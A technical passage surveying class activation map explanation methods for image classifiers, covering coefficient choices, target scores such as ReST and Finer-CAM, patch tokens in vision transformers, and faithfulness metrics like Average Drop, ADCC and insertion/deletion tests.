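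The comparison between stages is less fair than the one between methods. Xu and colleagues point out that heatmaps from early stages closely follow the bands of speech in the spectrogram, while the coarse ones also cover silence. Blanking the same number of pixels therefore removes more speech when the pixels are chosen with an early heatmap, whether or not that heatmap reflects what the network relied on.

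Another of their examples suggests that the early heatmaps contain little information about the class. They joined one second of speech from each of two speakers and made a heatmap for each speaker. In a good heatmap, the highlighted region should move from the left half to the right half when the target changes from the first speaker to the second.

| Method and stage | Share on the left half, left speaker (%) | Share on the left half, right speaker (%) |
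|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, first stage | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Grad-CAM, first stage | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| LayerCAM, last stage | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Grad-CAM, last stage | 76.3 | 19.6 |

Only Grad-CAM's last-stage heatmaps clearly separated the speakers. This result comes from a single recording, but it fits the general concern that fine detail can come from the input rather than the decision. The problem may lie more in the gradients than in the layers, since Lee and colleagues found class-specific information in early layers using relevance propagation.

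### Combining coarse and fine layers

Jiang and colleagues merge LayerCAM's heatmaps from several layers to get both a reliable position and fine detail. *Poly-CAM* does this without gradients. It starts with an ordinary heatmap from the last layer and works backward through the layers where the resolution changes. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute an ordinary weighted sum for the earlier layer, with one scalar per map, and apply the ReLU.
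2. Divide each value by the average of its block, where a block is the area that one location of the coarser heatmap covers.
3. Enlarge the coarser heatmap and multiply the two together.

Suppose the coarser heatmap has a value of 4 at some location, and the matching 2 × 2 block in the earlier layer has values of 3, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing these by their average, 1, and multiplying by 4 gives refined values of 12, 4, 0 and 0, which still average 4. A block ten times fainter, with values of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, would give the same result. In practice, interpolation between neighboring blocks changes the numbers a little. The deep layer therefore determines how much brightness each region gets, and the earlier layer determines where in the region it goes. Removing the division by the block average made the results much worse.

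Each map in the earlier layer still has one coefficient, but multiplying by the coarse heatmap rescales that coefficient at every location. The rescaling is the same for all channels, so *Poly-CAM* can dim the fence behind the dog but can't rescale channels differently at the same location.

*Poly-CAM* computes its scalars by masking the image. One version uses Score-CAM's test, and a second measures how far the class probability falls when the region highlighted by a map is hidden. A third combines the two. The second version more often highlights an object's surroundings, probably because a background may contribute to a correct classification without being enough on its own. On VGG-16, the method uses five layers with 1,472 channels in total, so the combined version needs nearly 3,000 forward passes per image.

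The table gives its results on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Score-CAM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| *Poly-CAM*, combined version | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

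The gains are small, and LayerCAM has a slightly better deletion score on VGG-16. The difference is clearer in the heatmaps. For a spotted salamander, *Poly-CAM* picked out the spots, while the other methods highlighted the whole animal. LayerCAM's heatmaps were also sharper than Grad-CAM's but noisier, which *Poly-CAM* attributes to the gradients. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) likewise build a finer heatmap step by step, using the relationship between adjacent layers whose maps differ in resolution.

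*A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes detail from the radar image itself. The method multiplies each activation map by its positive gradients, as in LayerCAM. It enlarges the result, shrinks the radar image to the same intermediate size, normalizes both and multiplies them. It then enlarges the products to the full image size and sums them, weighting each channel by one scalar, such as Grad-CAM's average gradient. The method therefore uses gradients at each location to suppress background within a map and one scalar per channel to rank the maps.

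Sun and colleagues tested the method on satellite radar images of aircraft and three types of ship. In 14 examples, its heatmaps covered the targets more completely than those of five other methods, and its heatmaps from early layers had less background noise than LayerCAM's. But they judged the heatmaps by eye, which is risky because the method multiplies by the image. A ship is much brighter than the sea around it in many radar images, so the product tends to outline the ship whatever the network relied on. Draelos and Carin say that an older pixel-level method, Gradient × Input, failed tests with randomized networks because it multiplies by the raw input.

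### The case for one coefficient per map

The main argument for using one coefficient per map is Cai's, that gradients are noisy. Averaging over a 14 × 14 map combines 196 gradients, and if their errors were independent, the average would have an error 14 times smaller than that of a single gradient.

How good this defense is depends on the network. If only one fully connected layer follows the maps, the gradients are the network's exact weights, so there is no noise to remove and averaging only loses information. With more layers after the maps, the gradients can change abruptly from one location to the next, and some of what averaging removes may be noise. Grad-CAM's small lead in the last stage of the speaker network is consistent with this. The gradients are noisiest in early layers, but a single coefficient per map does badly there anyway, because it can't separate the object from similar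 patterns in the background.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree on the last maps of a network with global average pooling, so the objection to using one coefficient per map doesn't apply there. LayerCAM can still differ from them on those maps, because clipping the gradients drops every channel that counts against the class. The objection matters most for networks like VGG-16, for earlier layers, and for any network that gives each location its own weights.

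One coefficient per map may also work better for outlining objects. Draelos and Carin recommend HiResCAM for explanation but suggest that Grad-CAM's larger, rounder highlights could help train segmentation networks.

### How much of the image one location depends on

Per-location coefficients assign evidence to locations in a layer's grid. Enlarging that grid to image size assumes that each location describes only the pixels beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this assumption a "huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks preserve a good deal of position information.

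A location's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. In VGG-16, if neighboring locations in a layer are j pixels apart, a 3 × 3 convolution widens the receptive field by 2j pixels, and a 2 × 2 pooling step widens it by j and doubles the spacing. The table gives the receptive field's width at the last convolutional layer in each of the network's five blocks.

| Block | Size of the maps | Width of the square drawn for one location (pixels) | Width of the receptive field (pixels) |
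|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |

A location in the last layer can depend on most of the picture. Earlier layers have much smaller receptive fields, which is another reason to use them, but HiResCAM's proof doesn't apply to them.

In the network with blocked weights, the lowest of the five usable rows is centered about 72 pixels from the top of the image. Half of 196 is 98, so this row can draw on pixels down to about pixel row 170, and the part of the image without any influence starts just below that. HiResCAM's heatmap, however, is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. It is correctly blank over the 24% of the image that can't affect the score, but the other 37% can affect the score and looks as if it had no influence.

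A receptive field includes every pixel that can affect a location, but pixels near its edge usually matter less than those in the middle. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) therefore tried to measure which pixels a location actually depends on. They changed an image in up to 500 small steps to push all the activations at one location toward zero, then mapped the pixels that had changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some locations in ResNet-101's 7 × 7 grid depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background.

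The displacement was larger in networks that recognize faces. In a 34-layer network, the locations in the top row depended mostly on the pixels beneath them, but in deeper networks they depended on the center of the face instead.

Zhang and Günther conclude that class activation maps are unreliable for deep networks. They support this with a few example images, and their method finds the pixels through which an activation is easiest to suppress, which may differ from the pixels that produced it. But if activations are often displaced from their source pixels, a heatmap could be bright on the forehead when the evidence came from the nose. A separate coefficient for each location wouldn't correct this, because the displacement happens in the layers before the activation maps.

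## Which score should the coefficients explain?

The coefficients depend on the score being explained, whether each one covers a whole map or a single location. Changing the score therefore changes the heatmap, even if the network, image, layer and method stay the same. Most methods explain the logit y^c, which rises with every feature the network associates with the class. For example, fur raises the logit for "cat", even though dogs also have fur.

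### The logit and the probability

The probability p^c depends on the other classes' scores as well. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p^c = y^c − ln Σ_d exp(y^d)

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the activations. Differentiating both sides, and using ∇p^c = p^c ∇ln p^c, gives

∇p^c = p^c (∇y^c − Σ_d p^d ∇y^d)

The sum is the average gradient of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. A feature that raises every likely class equally therefore has a gradient of zero. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the same formula can be written as a set of comparisons:

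∇p^c = p^c Σ_{d≠c} p^d (∇y^c − ∇y^d)

Cai shows that this relation also holds for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps before the ReLU. The heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes.

The first cat and dog example has a feature that both classes share. Its channels detect pointed ears, fur and a dog's muzzle, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −1 for "cat" and −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for "dog". Suppose these are the only two classes and the network averages each map before applying the weights. The logits are then 0.375 for "cat" and 1.625 for "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 0.22. Leaving out the common factor 1/Z, the coefficients for that probability are

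0.22 × 0.78 × (1.5, 0, −2) = (0.26, 0, −0.35)

Fur no longer counts. The bottom left location, which has more fur than ears, falls from 0.78 of the heatmap's maximum to 0.5.

The factor p^c(1 − p^c), here 0.22 × 0.78, shrinks as the network becomes certain. At a probability of 0.9999 it would be about 0.0001. In exact arithmetic this shrinkage wouldn't matter, because normalizing the heatmap cancels the factor. For the same reason, p^c and ln p^c give the same normalized heatmap.

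In practice the probability heatmap can still fail. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 assigned a probability above 1 − 10^−15 to an axolotl, a kind of salamander. The logit heatmap highlighted the animal, but the probability heatmap didn't. Cai attributes this to vanishing gradients, but rounding is probably a major cause. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds such a probability to exactly 1, so the term for the class's own gradient becomes zero. A small constant added to the divisor, as in AiTLAS, can also outweigh what is left.

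The logit has the opposite weakness. In a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability heatmap didn't.

### ReST combines the two

Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log probability, and calls this score ReST, for residual softmax target-class:

ReST = y^c + ln p^c

Its gradient is

∇y^c + Σ_{d≠c} p^d (∇y^c − ∇y^d)

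The first term remains when the prediction is certain, and the second compares the class with the other classes when it isn't. In the example, the bottom-left location gets 0.64 of the maximum, compared with 0.78 for the logit and 0.5 for the probability.

The table compares the three scores on the ImageNet validation images, using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. Cai's comparison appears to list ShapleyCAM's results for ReST, so the last column instead gives Grad-CAM's results from the main experiment. The two methods' results differ by less than 0.2 points.

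| Measure | Logit | Probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence (%), lower is better | 30.2 | 32.6 | 18.7 |
| Images where confidence rose (%) | 23.7 | 21.4 | 33.8 |
| Drop after removing highlighted parts (%), higher is better | 42.2 | 38.9 | 51.9 |
| Average brightness of the heatmap (%), lower is better | 27.6 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| ADCC, higher is better | 77.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 |

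ReST leads on the first three measures, but its heatmaps are also much brighter. A brighter heatmap keeps more of the picture when used as a mask and removes more when inverted, so brightness alone could produce much of the lead. The logit scores slightly better on ADCC, which penalizes brightness.

The size of the gap is also puzzling. When the network is nearly certain, the second term of ReST's gradient almost disappears, so ReST's heatmap should look like the logit's. The averages could differ this much only if the results changed a great deal on pictures where the network was uncertain, or if something else differed between the runs.

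### A separate yes-or-no score for each class

Oh and Noh distorted the logit heatmap by adding the same number to a channel's weights for every class. This doesn't change the probability heatmap, because the formula for ∇p^c subtracts the weighted average of the gradients from the class's own gradient, and the added number cancels.

Oh and Noh instead explain their second output branch. They build it by copying the network's final layers with new weights, and train it while the rest of the network stays fixed. Its output for a class with score y is

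σ(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y))

The sigmoid function turns each score into a probability independently of the other scores. Each training picture is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the rest, so the training gives the single positive label extra weight.

With ResNet-50, the new branch reduced Grad-CAM's average drop from 46.4% to 19.1% on photographs of 200 bird species and from 29.5% to 3.7% on 196 car models. The results for VGG-16 were mixed. LayerCAM's average drop rose from 37.2% to 41.6% on birds, and the original class activation map's rose from 31.5% to 43.6% on cars. These increases contradict Oh and Noh's claim that their method lowers the drop "without exception or trade-offs".

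The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new score. The method also discards negative coefficients, which tends to enlarge the heatmap and so keeps more of the picture in the test. Testing the old score with only positive coefficients would have separated the two effects.

### Finer-CAM compares the class with a named rival

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which rival class to compare against, instead of leaving that to the probability. The paper's example is the blue grosbeak, which resembles another blue bird, the grandala. The classifier's weights for the two species are so similar that their ordinary heatmaps for a grosbeak picture look almost the same. Both highlight the blue body but barely highlight the wings, whose color tells the species apart.

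Finer-CAM explains the difference between the target class c and a similar class d:

y^c − γ y^d

Here γ sets the strength of the comparison. A gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so for Grad-CAM the new coefficients are

α_k^{c,d} = α_k^c − γ α_k^d

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 removes any feature that supports both classes equally. In a two-class network, γ = 1 gives the same normalized heatmap as explaining the probability, but without the factor that shrinks when the network is certain. The method needs the classifier's score for the rival class but doesn't need an image of that class.

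Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and average the weighted sums for the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. The table shows what one comparison at γ = 0.6 would give for the cat and dog example.

| Score explained for "cat" | Ears | Fur | Muzzle | Bottom left, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.78 |
| Probability | 0.26 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
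| ReST | 2.17 | 0.5 | −2.55 | 0.64 |
| Finer-CAM | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.59 |

The subtraction has to happen before the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting one finished heatmap from another gives noisy results. Subtracting first also means that Finer-CAM can mark a location that counts against the target. Suppose the weighted sum at some location is −1 for the target and −3 for the rival. With γ = 0.6 the difference is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. Finer-CAM marks the location, although it counts against both classes, because it counts more strongly against the rival.

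### Results on birds and cars

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by hiding the 5% of pixels where each heatmap was brightest and measuring how much further the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. They call this the relative drop, and higher is better. For the two datasets with boxes around the objects, they also measured the share of the heatmap's brightness inside the box. The networks used CLIP's image encoder with a newly trained linear classifier.

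| Method and dataset | Relative drop, ordinary (points) | Relative drop, Finer-CAM (points) | Brightness in the box, ordinary (%) | Brightness in the box, Finer-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 525 bird species | 17.4 | 19.2 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, 200 bird species | 10.1 | 11.2 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| Grad-CAM, 196 car models | 5.5 | 6.0 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| LayerCAM, 525 bird species | 18.6 | 20.1 | – | – |
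| LayerCAM, 200 bird species | 10.6 | 11.0 | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| LayerCAM, 196 car models | 5.9 | 6.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |

The improvements are small but consistent. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a second image encoder, DINOv2, the relative drop improved in 14 of 15 combinations of method and dataset. The usual deletion test, which tracks only the target's probability, showed almost no difference.

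The relative drop favors Finer-CAM because it rewards separating the target from its closest rival, which Finer-CAM is designed to do. The boxes are a more independent check, and they suggest that the comparison removes some background, especially for birds. But a box contains the whole animal, so it can't show whether the heatmap highlights the detail that distinguishes the target from its rival.

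### The choice of reference class

The heatmap for a picture depends on which class the target class is compared with. For an Andean siskin, a small bird with yellow markings, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. The three most similar classes also have yellow on their bodies. When Finer-CAM compared the siskin with each of them in turn, it highlighted the wing, then the head, then the back. Each heatmap explains a different score, so none is the single correct explanation.

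On the 525 bird species, Grad-CAM's relative drop was 17.4 points without a reference class. It was 19.8 when the reference was the class with the second-highest score, 17.8 with the third and 17.4 with the fourth. The lower figures for the third and fourth classes are partly due to the test, which always measures the drop against the closest rival. A heatmap that correctly showed what separates the target from the fourth class would not score higher for it.

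The relative drop also depended on the strength of the comparison, peaking at γ = 0.8 and then falling slightly. Reversing the comparison to y^d − y^c highlights image features that favor the rival class. This is more specific than negating the gradients of y^c, which shows what counts against class c without comparing it to a specific alternative.

Zhang and colleagues report two situations in which Finer-CAM helps little. When no other class resembles the target, there is little to subtract, so the result is close to the ordinary heatmap. When the network misclassifies an image, Grad-CAM often highlights large areas outside the object, and Finer-CAM does no better. Such a heatmap isn't necessarily wrong, because the network may have relied on the background.

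Explaining an error also requires choosing between the predicted class and the true one. Cai uses the predicted class. When ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the "hammerhead" heatmap highlighted the shark's tail, which suggests a possible cause of the mistake. A "tiger shark" heatmap would have shown the evidence for the correct class instead.

### Captions, answers and feature vectors

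The score can also belong to a caption or to an answer to a question about a picture. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for captions explain the caption's log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. The formula for ln p^c applies to each word, with the other words the network could have chosen in place of the other classes, so a word that grammar makes nearly certain adds almost nothing to the heatmap. An answer works like a class when the network picks it from a fixed list, so its logit can serve as the score.

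Other networks recognize a picture by comparing it with labeled examples. *Feature Activation Map* explains the similarity between the two pictures. In the simplest case the network averages each activation map, which gives a feature vector z with one number per channel. If z′ is the vector for the labeled example, the cosine similarity is

s = Σ_k z_k z′_k / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of z. Each term of the sum is one channel's contribution. The method rescales the contributions to the range from 0 to 1 and uses them as coefficients, without a ReLU.

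The rescaling discards the sign of each contribution. Contributions of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1 become 1, 0.4 and 0, and a channel that contributed nothing would get 0.2. The heatmap therefore can't show that a feature made the two pictures less alike. As in LIFT-CAM, the coefficients are contributions, which already include the activations, so multiplying them by the maps counts the activations twice.

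The paper tested five networks on bird species absent from their training data. Each network compared a picture with one example from each of five species. Masking the picture with the heatmap lowered its similarity to the matching example by an average of 8.0% to 14.7%, depending on the network. The paper didn't test any competing method, because it argues that earlier methods can't work without a fully connected classifier. That claim is too strong for Grad-CAM, which needs only a differentiable score, such as cosine similarity.

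Grad-CAM would give a different kind of heatmap, however. Cosine similarity doesn't change when all of z grows by the same factor, so

Σ_k z_k ∂s/∂z_k = 0

If z is the plain average of the maps, Grad-CAM's weighted sum averages zero over the picture. Features at places with positive values push the picture toward the example, so features at other places must push it away, even when the two pictures are very similar.

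### Text as the target

CLIP scores a phrase by the similarity between its text vector and the image's vector, so any phrase can be the target. gScoreCAM, the faster version of Score-CAM, also explains these scores. Eshghi and colleagues warn that the heatmap depends on the phrase's wording, and recommend testing how much it changes with the prompt or the reference class.

Zhang and colleagues applied their comparison to phrases. For a bird with red shoulder patches, the phrase "red epaulets" alone produced only a weak response in Grad-CAM. Subtracting the score for "bird" made the heatmap fall on the patches. If u is the image's vector and t^c and t^d are the text vectors, all scaled to length 1, then

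u·t^c − γ u·t^d = u·(t^c − γ t^d)

Subtracting a phrase is thus the same as searching for a new direction in the text space, one with less of "bird" in it.

They also used phrases to check a bird classifier. They made a CLIP heatmap for each of the attributes that most distinguish two species, such as the crest, and compared these with Finer-CAM's heatmap for the classifier. In two examples the classifier's heatmap matched the heatmap for one of the attributes, which they took as evidence that the classifier had learned real differences between the species. But the classifier was built on CLIP's image encoder, so if that encoder puts a feature in the wrong place, both heatmaps can be wrong in the same way and still agree.

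### Patch tokens instead of convolutional maps

The CLIP encoder in these experiments is a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and represents each one by a token, a list of 768 numbers. Arranging the first number of every token by patch position gives a 14 × 14 grid, and doing the same with the other numbers gives 767 more. These grids can replace the activation maps A^k in the general form without changing it.

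Many vision transformers compute the class score from a class token, which has no position in the image. The patch tokens leaving the last layer then can't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the maps have to come from an earlier point in the network. Token values are also often negative, so setting negative gradients to zero, as LayerCAM does, can discard evidence for the class.

The larger difference is what a position means. In a convolutional network, a location's receptive field grows gradually. Attention can combine a patch with any other patch in a single layer. In simplified form, the token x_i becomes

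x_i + Σ_j a_ij V x_j

where the attention weights a_ij say how much patch i takes from patch j, and V is a learned matrix. The first term, the skip connection, keeps what the token already held. The second can bring in information from the far side of the picture. A token over the sky may thus carry evidence that came from a bird, and the heatmap would mark the sky.

Cai's results for Swin Transformers, which restrict attention to windows of nearby patches, show that the general form can still work. The table gives ADCC scores for Grad-CAM and random coefficients at two points in each network, first just before the final pooling and then before the attention step of the last block.

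| Network | Random, before pooling | Grad-CAM, before pooling | Random, before the last attention step | Grad-CAM, before the last attention step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 45.4 | 75.1 | 46.5 | 29.0 |
| Swin-S | 48.9 | 77.5 | 49.2 | 35.2 |
| Swin-B | 47.0 | 76.1 | 48.2 | 27.4 |
| Swin-L | 47.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 34.5 |

Grad-CAM does far better than chance just before pooling, so the tokens there must still carry a good deal of information about where the evidence is. Before the last attention step, it does worse than chance. Random coefficients score about the same at both points, which suggests that the problem lies more in the gradients than in the maps. The skip connection may be one reason. The earlier maps come from the branch that leads into the attention step, so their gradients leave out any effect the tokens have through the skip connection.

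Even before pooling, masking the picture with Grad-CAM's heatmap reduced the Swin networks' confidence by 26% to 34% on average, compared with 14% for ResNet-50. We would expect a larger drop if tokens indicated position less reliably, but the networks may also react differently to masked pictures.

Looking at the attention weights doesn't solve the problem. Eshghi and colleagues explain that these weights show how tokens exchange information, not which tokens matter for the decision. They describe a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that passes relevance backward from the score through the attention steps and skip connections to the image patches. This method tracks evidence that has moved between positions, which a weighted sum of one layer's tokens can't do, but it needs access to the network's internal components and rules for each of them.

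## Which coefficients work best, and how can anyone tell?

A network such as VGG-16 has no known correct coefficients to check against, so researchers compare methods indirectly. Some tests alter the picture where the heatmap is bright and record how the network's output changes, which is meant to measure faithfulness. Others measure localization by comparing the heatmap with an object that people have marked. Tests often rank the methods differently, even when they are of the same kind.

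### Tests that alter the picture

Average Drop and Increase in Confidence use the heatmap as a mask. The tester multiplies each pixel by the heatmap's value there, from 0 to 1, and runs the network on the result. If p is the class probability for the original picture and o the probability for the masked one, the drop in percent is

100 × max(0, p − o) / p

Average Drop is the mean drop over all the test pictures, and lower is better. Increase in Confidence, also called Average Increase, is the percentage of pictures for which o is larger than p. Suppose masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 for one picture and raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 for another. The drops are 25% and 0%, so Average Drop is 12.5% and Increase in Confidence is 50%. Neither measure depends on the size of an increase.

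Insertion and deletion alter the picture step by step. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and its score is the area under the curve of the class probability. If the probability starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels disappears, the area is

0.25 × (0.8/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.275

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 give an area of 0.6. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

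Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixels in a heatmap, while Average Drop also depends on their values. Squaring every value keeps the pixels in the same order, so the insertion and deletion scores don't change. But it also lowers a value of 0.5 to 0.25, which darkens the mask and usually makes Average Drop worse.

All four measures are meant to test faithfulness, but they use pictures unlike the ones the network was trained on. A newer test, ROAD (short for "remove and debias"), tries to reduce this problem by replacing the removed pixels with noisy blends of their neighbors. Kaczmarek and colleagues remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the brightest on the map and once with the dimmest, and average half the difference in confidence. If the confidence is 0.7 without the dimmest fifth and 0.3 without the brightest fifth, the score for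 that step is 0.2. A negative score means the dim parts affected the network's confidence more than the bright ones did.

### Tests against marked objects

The pointing game checks whether the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the marked object. If it does in 7 of 10 pictures, the score is 70%. Box overlap uses more of the heatmap. The tester draws a box around the bright region, then divides the area it shares with the hand-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. If two 10 × 10 pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 3 pixels, they share 70 pixels and cover 130, so their overlap is 0.54. If they are offset by 4 pixels, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, which is below the commonly required 0.5.

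Both tests measure localization, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relied on the marked object. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong assumption. Cai left box overlap out of the 12-network comparison for this reason, but also called agreement with human logic a more reliable way to judge heatmaps. That standard has much the same weakness, because a network can base its output on something a person wouldn't accept as a reason.

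### Fake-CAM and ADCC

Poppi and colleagues showed that a heatmap can get a good (low) Average Drop without showing which parts of a picture matter to the network. They invented Fake-CAM, a heatmap with a value of 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner, so masking a picture with it changes almost nothing. (Their formula gives every activation map the same coefficient, which would produce the average of the maps rather than this heatmap.) On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% with VGG-16 and 0.38% with ResNet-50. The best real method, Score-CAM, had 26.13% and 8.61%.

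Fake-CAM also had the highest Average Increase on four of the six networks, at 45% to 48%. A negligible change to a picture should raise the class probability about as often as it lowers it, so any such change would probably score close to these figures. Score-CAM's 46.0% on ResNet-50 is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence.

On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, as a fake method should (32.87 against 11.12, where lower is better). But it scored better on insertion (35.70 against 19.56, where higher is better), even though the order of the pixels in its uniform heatmap is arbitrary.

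As a remedy, Poppi's team proposed ADCC, which combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap for the original picture and the heatmap for the masked one, rescaled so that it can't be negative.
- Complexity is the average brightness of the heatmap.
- Average Drop is the measure described above, written as a fraction.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of the coherency and the complements of the other two:

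ADCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the three terms in the mean are 0.69, 0.84 and 0.34, which gives 0.53. A single term close to zero pulls the mean toward zero. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is 0.01%.

The new measure also changed the ranking of the real methods. The table gives both measures in percent.

| Network and measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
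|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Average Drop (lower is better) | 66.4 | 32.9 | 36.7 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, ADCC (higher is better) | 53.5 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-50, Average Drop | 33.0 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50, ADCC | 75.3 | 75.9 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| ResNeXt-50, Average Drop | 28.1 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| ResNeXt-50, ADCC | 76.1 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 75.4 |

On VGG-16 the order stays the same. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM moves from last place to first because its heatmaps are only about half as bright as the others. Whether that makes them better explanations depends on how bright a good heatmap should be. In ADCC, the equal weighting of the three parts determines the answer.

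ADCC also has a weakness, since a heatmap that never changes gets a perfect coherency score. A method that marked the central 40% of every picture, whatever the class, would have a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.4. Even if the class probability fell by 60% on average, its ADCC would be 58%, higher than Grad-CAM's on VGG-16. Random coefficients scored between 42% and 51% in Cai's tests, so an ADCC of 50% should count as a failure.

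### When the measure becomes the target

SyCAM, a system by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, searches for the coefficient formula that scores best on a measure the user chooses. It builds formulas from the average gradients, versions that keep only the largest of them, Score-CAM's masked scores and Ablation-CAM's score drops. It can add these, multiply them or apply a ReLU. The search discards formulas that score the same on ten sample images, tests the others on larger and larger sets, and returns the best one found within a time limit, usually 24 hours.

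The table shows results for 3,925 ImageNet pictures from ten classes. The insertion and deletion tests here blur pixels instead of blanking them and measure how much the class score changes, so higher is better for both.

| Network and measure | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Best formula found | Parts of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.6075 | 0.6017 | 0.6049 | 0.6079 | Gradients |
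| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.5435 | 0.5349 | 0.5402 | 0.5435 | Grad-CAM itself |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.3344 | 0.3385 | 0.3523 | 0.3579 | Gradients, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.0957 | 0.1422 | 0.1160 | 0.1422 | Score-CAM itself |
| VGG-19, deletion | 0.3337 | 0.3340 | 0.3454 | 0.3454 | Ablation-CAM itself |
| VGG-19, insertion | 0.0996 | 0.1422 | 0.1146 | 0.1424 | Gradients, Score-CAM |

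Half of the searches returned an existing method, and none of the others improved on the best existing method by more than 0.006. The researchers also scored the formulas on the same pictures they had used to choose them, so some of this gain may be luck. No formula was best in every case, which is more informative than the small gains. Among the existing methods on VGG-16, Ablation-CAM scored best on deletion and Score-CAM on insertion. The best method also varied by class. In a shorter deletion test on ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM was the best existing method for five of the ten classes, Grad-CAM for three and Score-CAM for two.

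In a search for the formula with the lowest Average Drop, using VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC pictures, the result when only gradients were available was ReLU of the average gradient. This formula drops every channel that counts against the class, and it reduced Average Drop from 30.4% to 20.5%. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues identify it with Grad-CAM++, citing Lerma and Lucas, but the simplified method of Lerma and Lucas clips the gradients before averaging them, not after. Adding the other parts reduced Average Drop to 15.6%, compared with 16.2% for Score-CAM, which has no negative coefficients. Average Drop favors removing negative coefficients because, when the activations are non-negative, this can only brighten the weighted sum, and a brighter mask hides less of the picture.

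Such a search is riskiest when it is used to make heatmaps match what experts have marked. Luque-Cerpa's team trained a ResNet-50 to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays with over 95% accuracy, then searched for formulas whose heatmaps matched the infected areas marked on 2,913 images. One measure was the share of the brightest pixels that fell inside the marked area, counting only as many pixels as the area contains. The best formula scored 19.7%, compared with 18.6% for Grad-CAM. The other was the share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the area, which rose from 15.7% to 16.1%. The best formula on this second measure raised the average gradient to the fifth power, so doubling a channel's average gradient multiplies its weight by 32, and a few channels dominate the heatmap.

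Even after a search for a formula that agreed with experts, about four fifths of the brightest pixels lay outside the infection. The maps may be too coarse, or the network may use something other than the infection. In one X-ray, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted an area outside the patient's body, while the new formula's map concentrated more on the infection. The paper describes the new map as more accurate. But the highlighted area may have been a sign that the network relied on a shortcut, which a formula chosen for its agreement with experts would hide.

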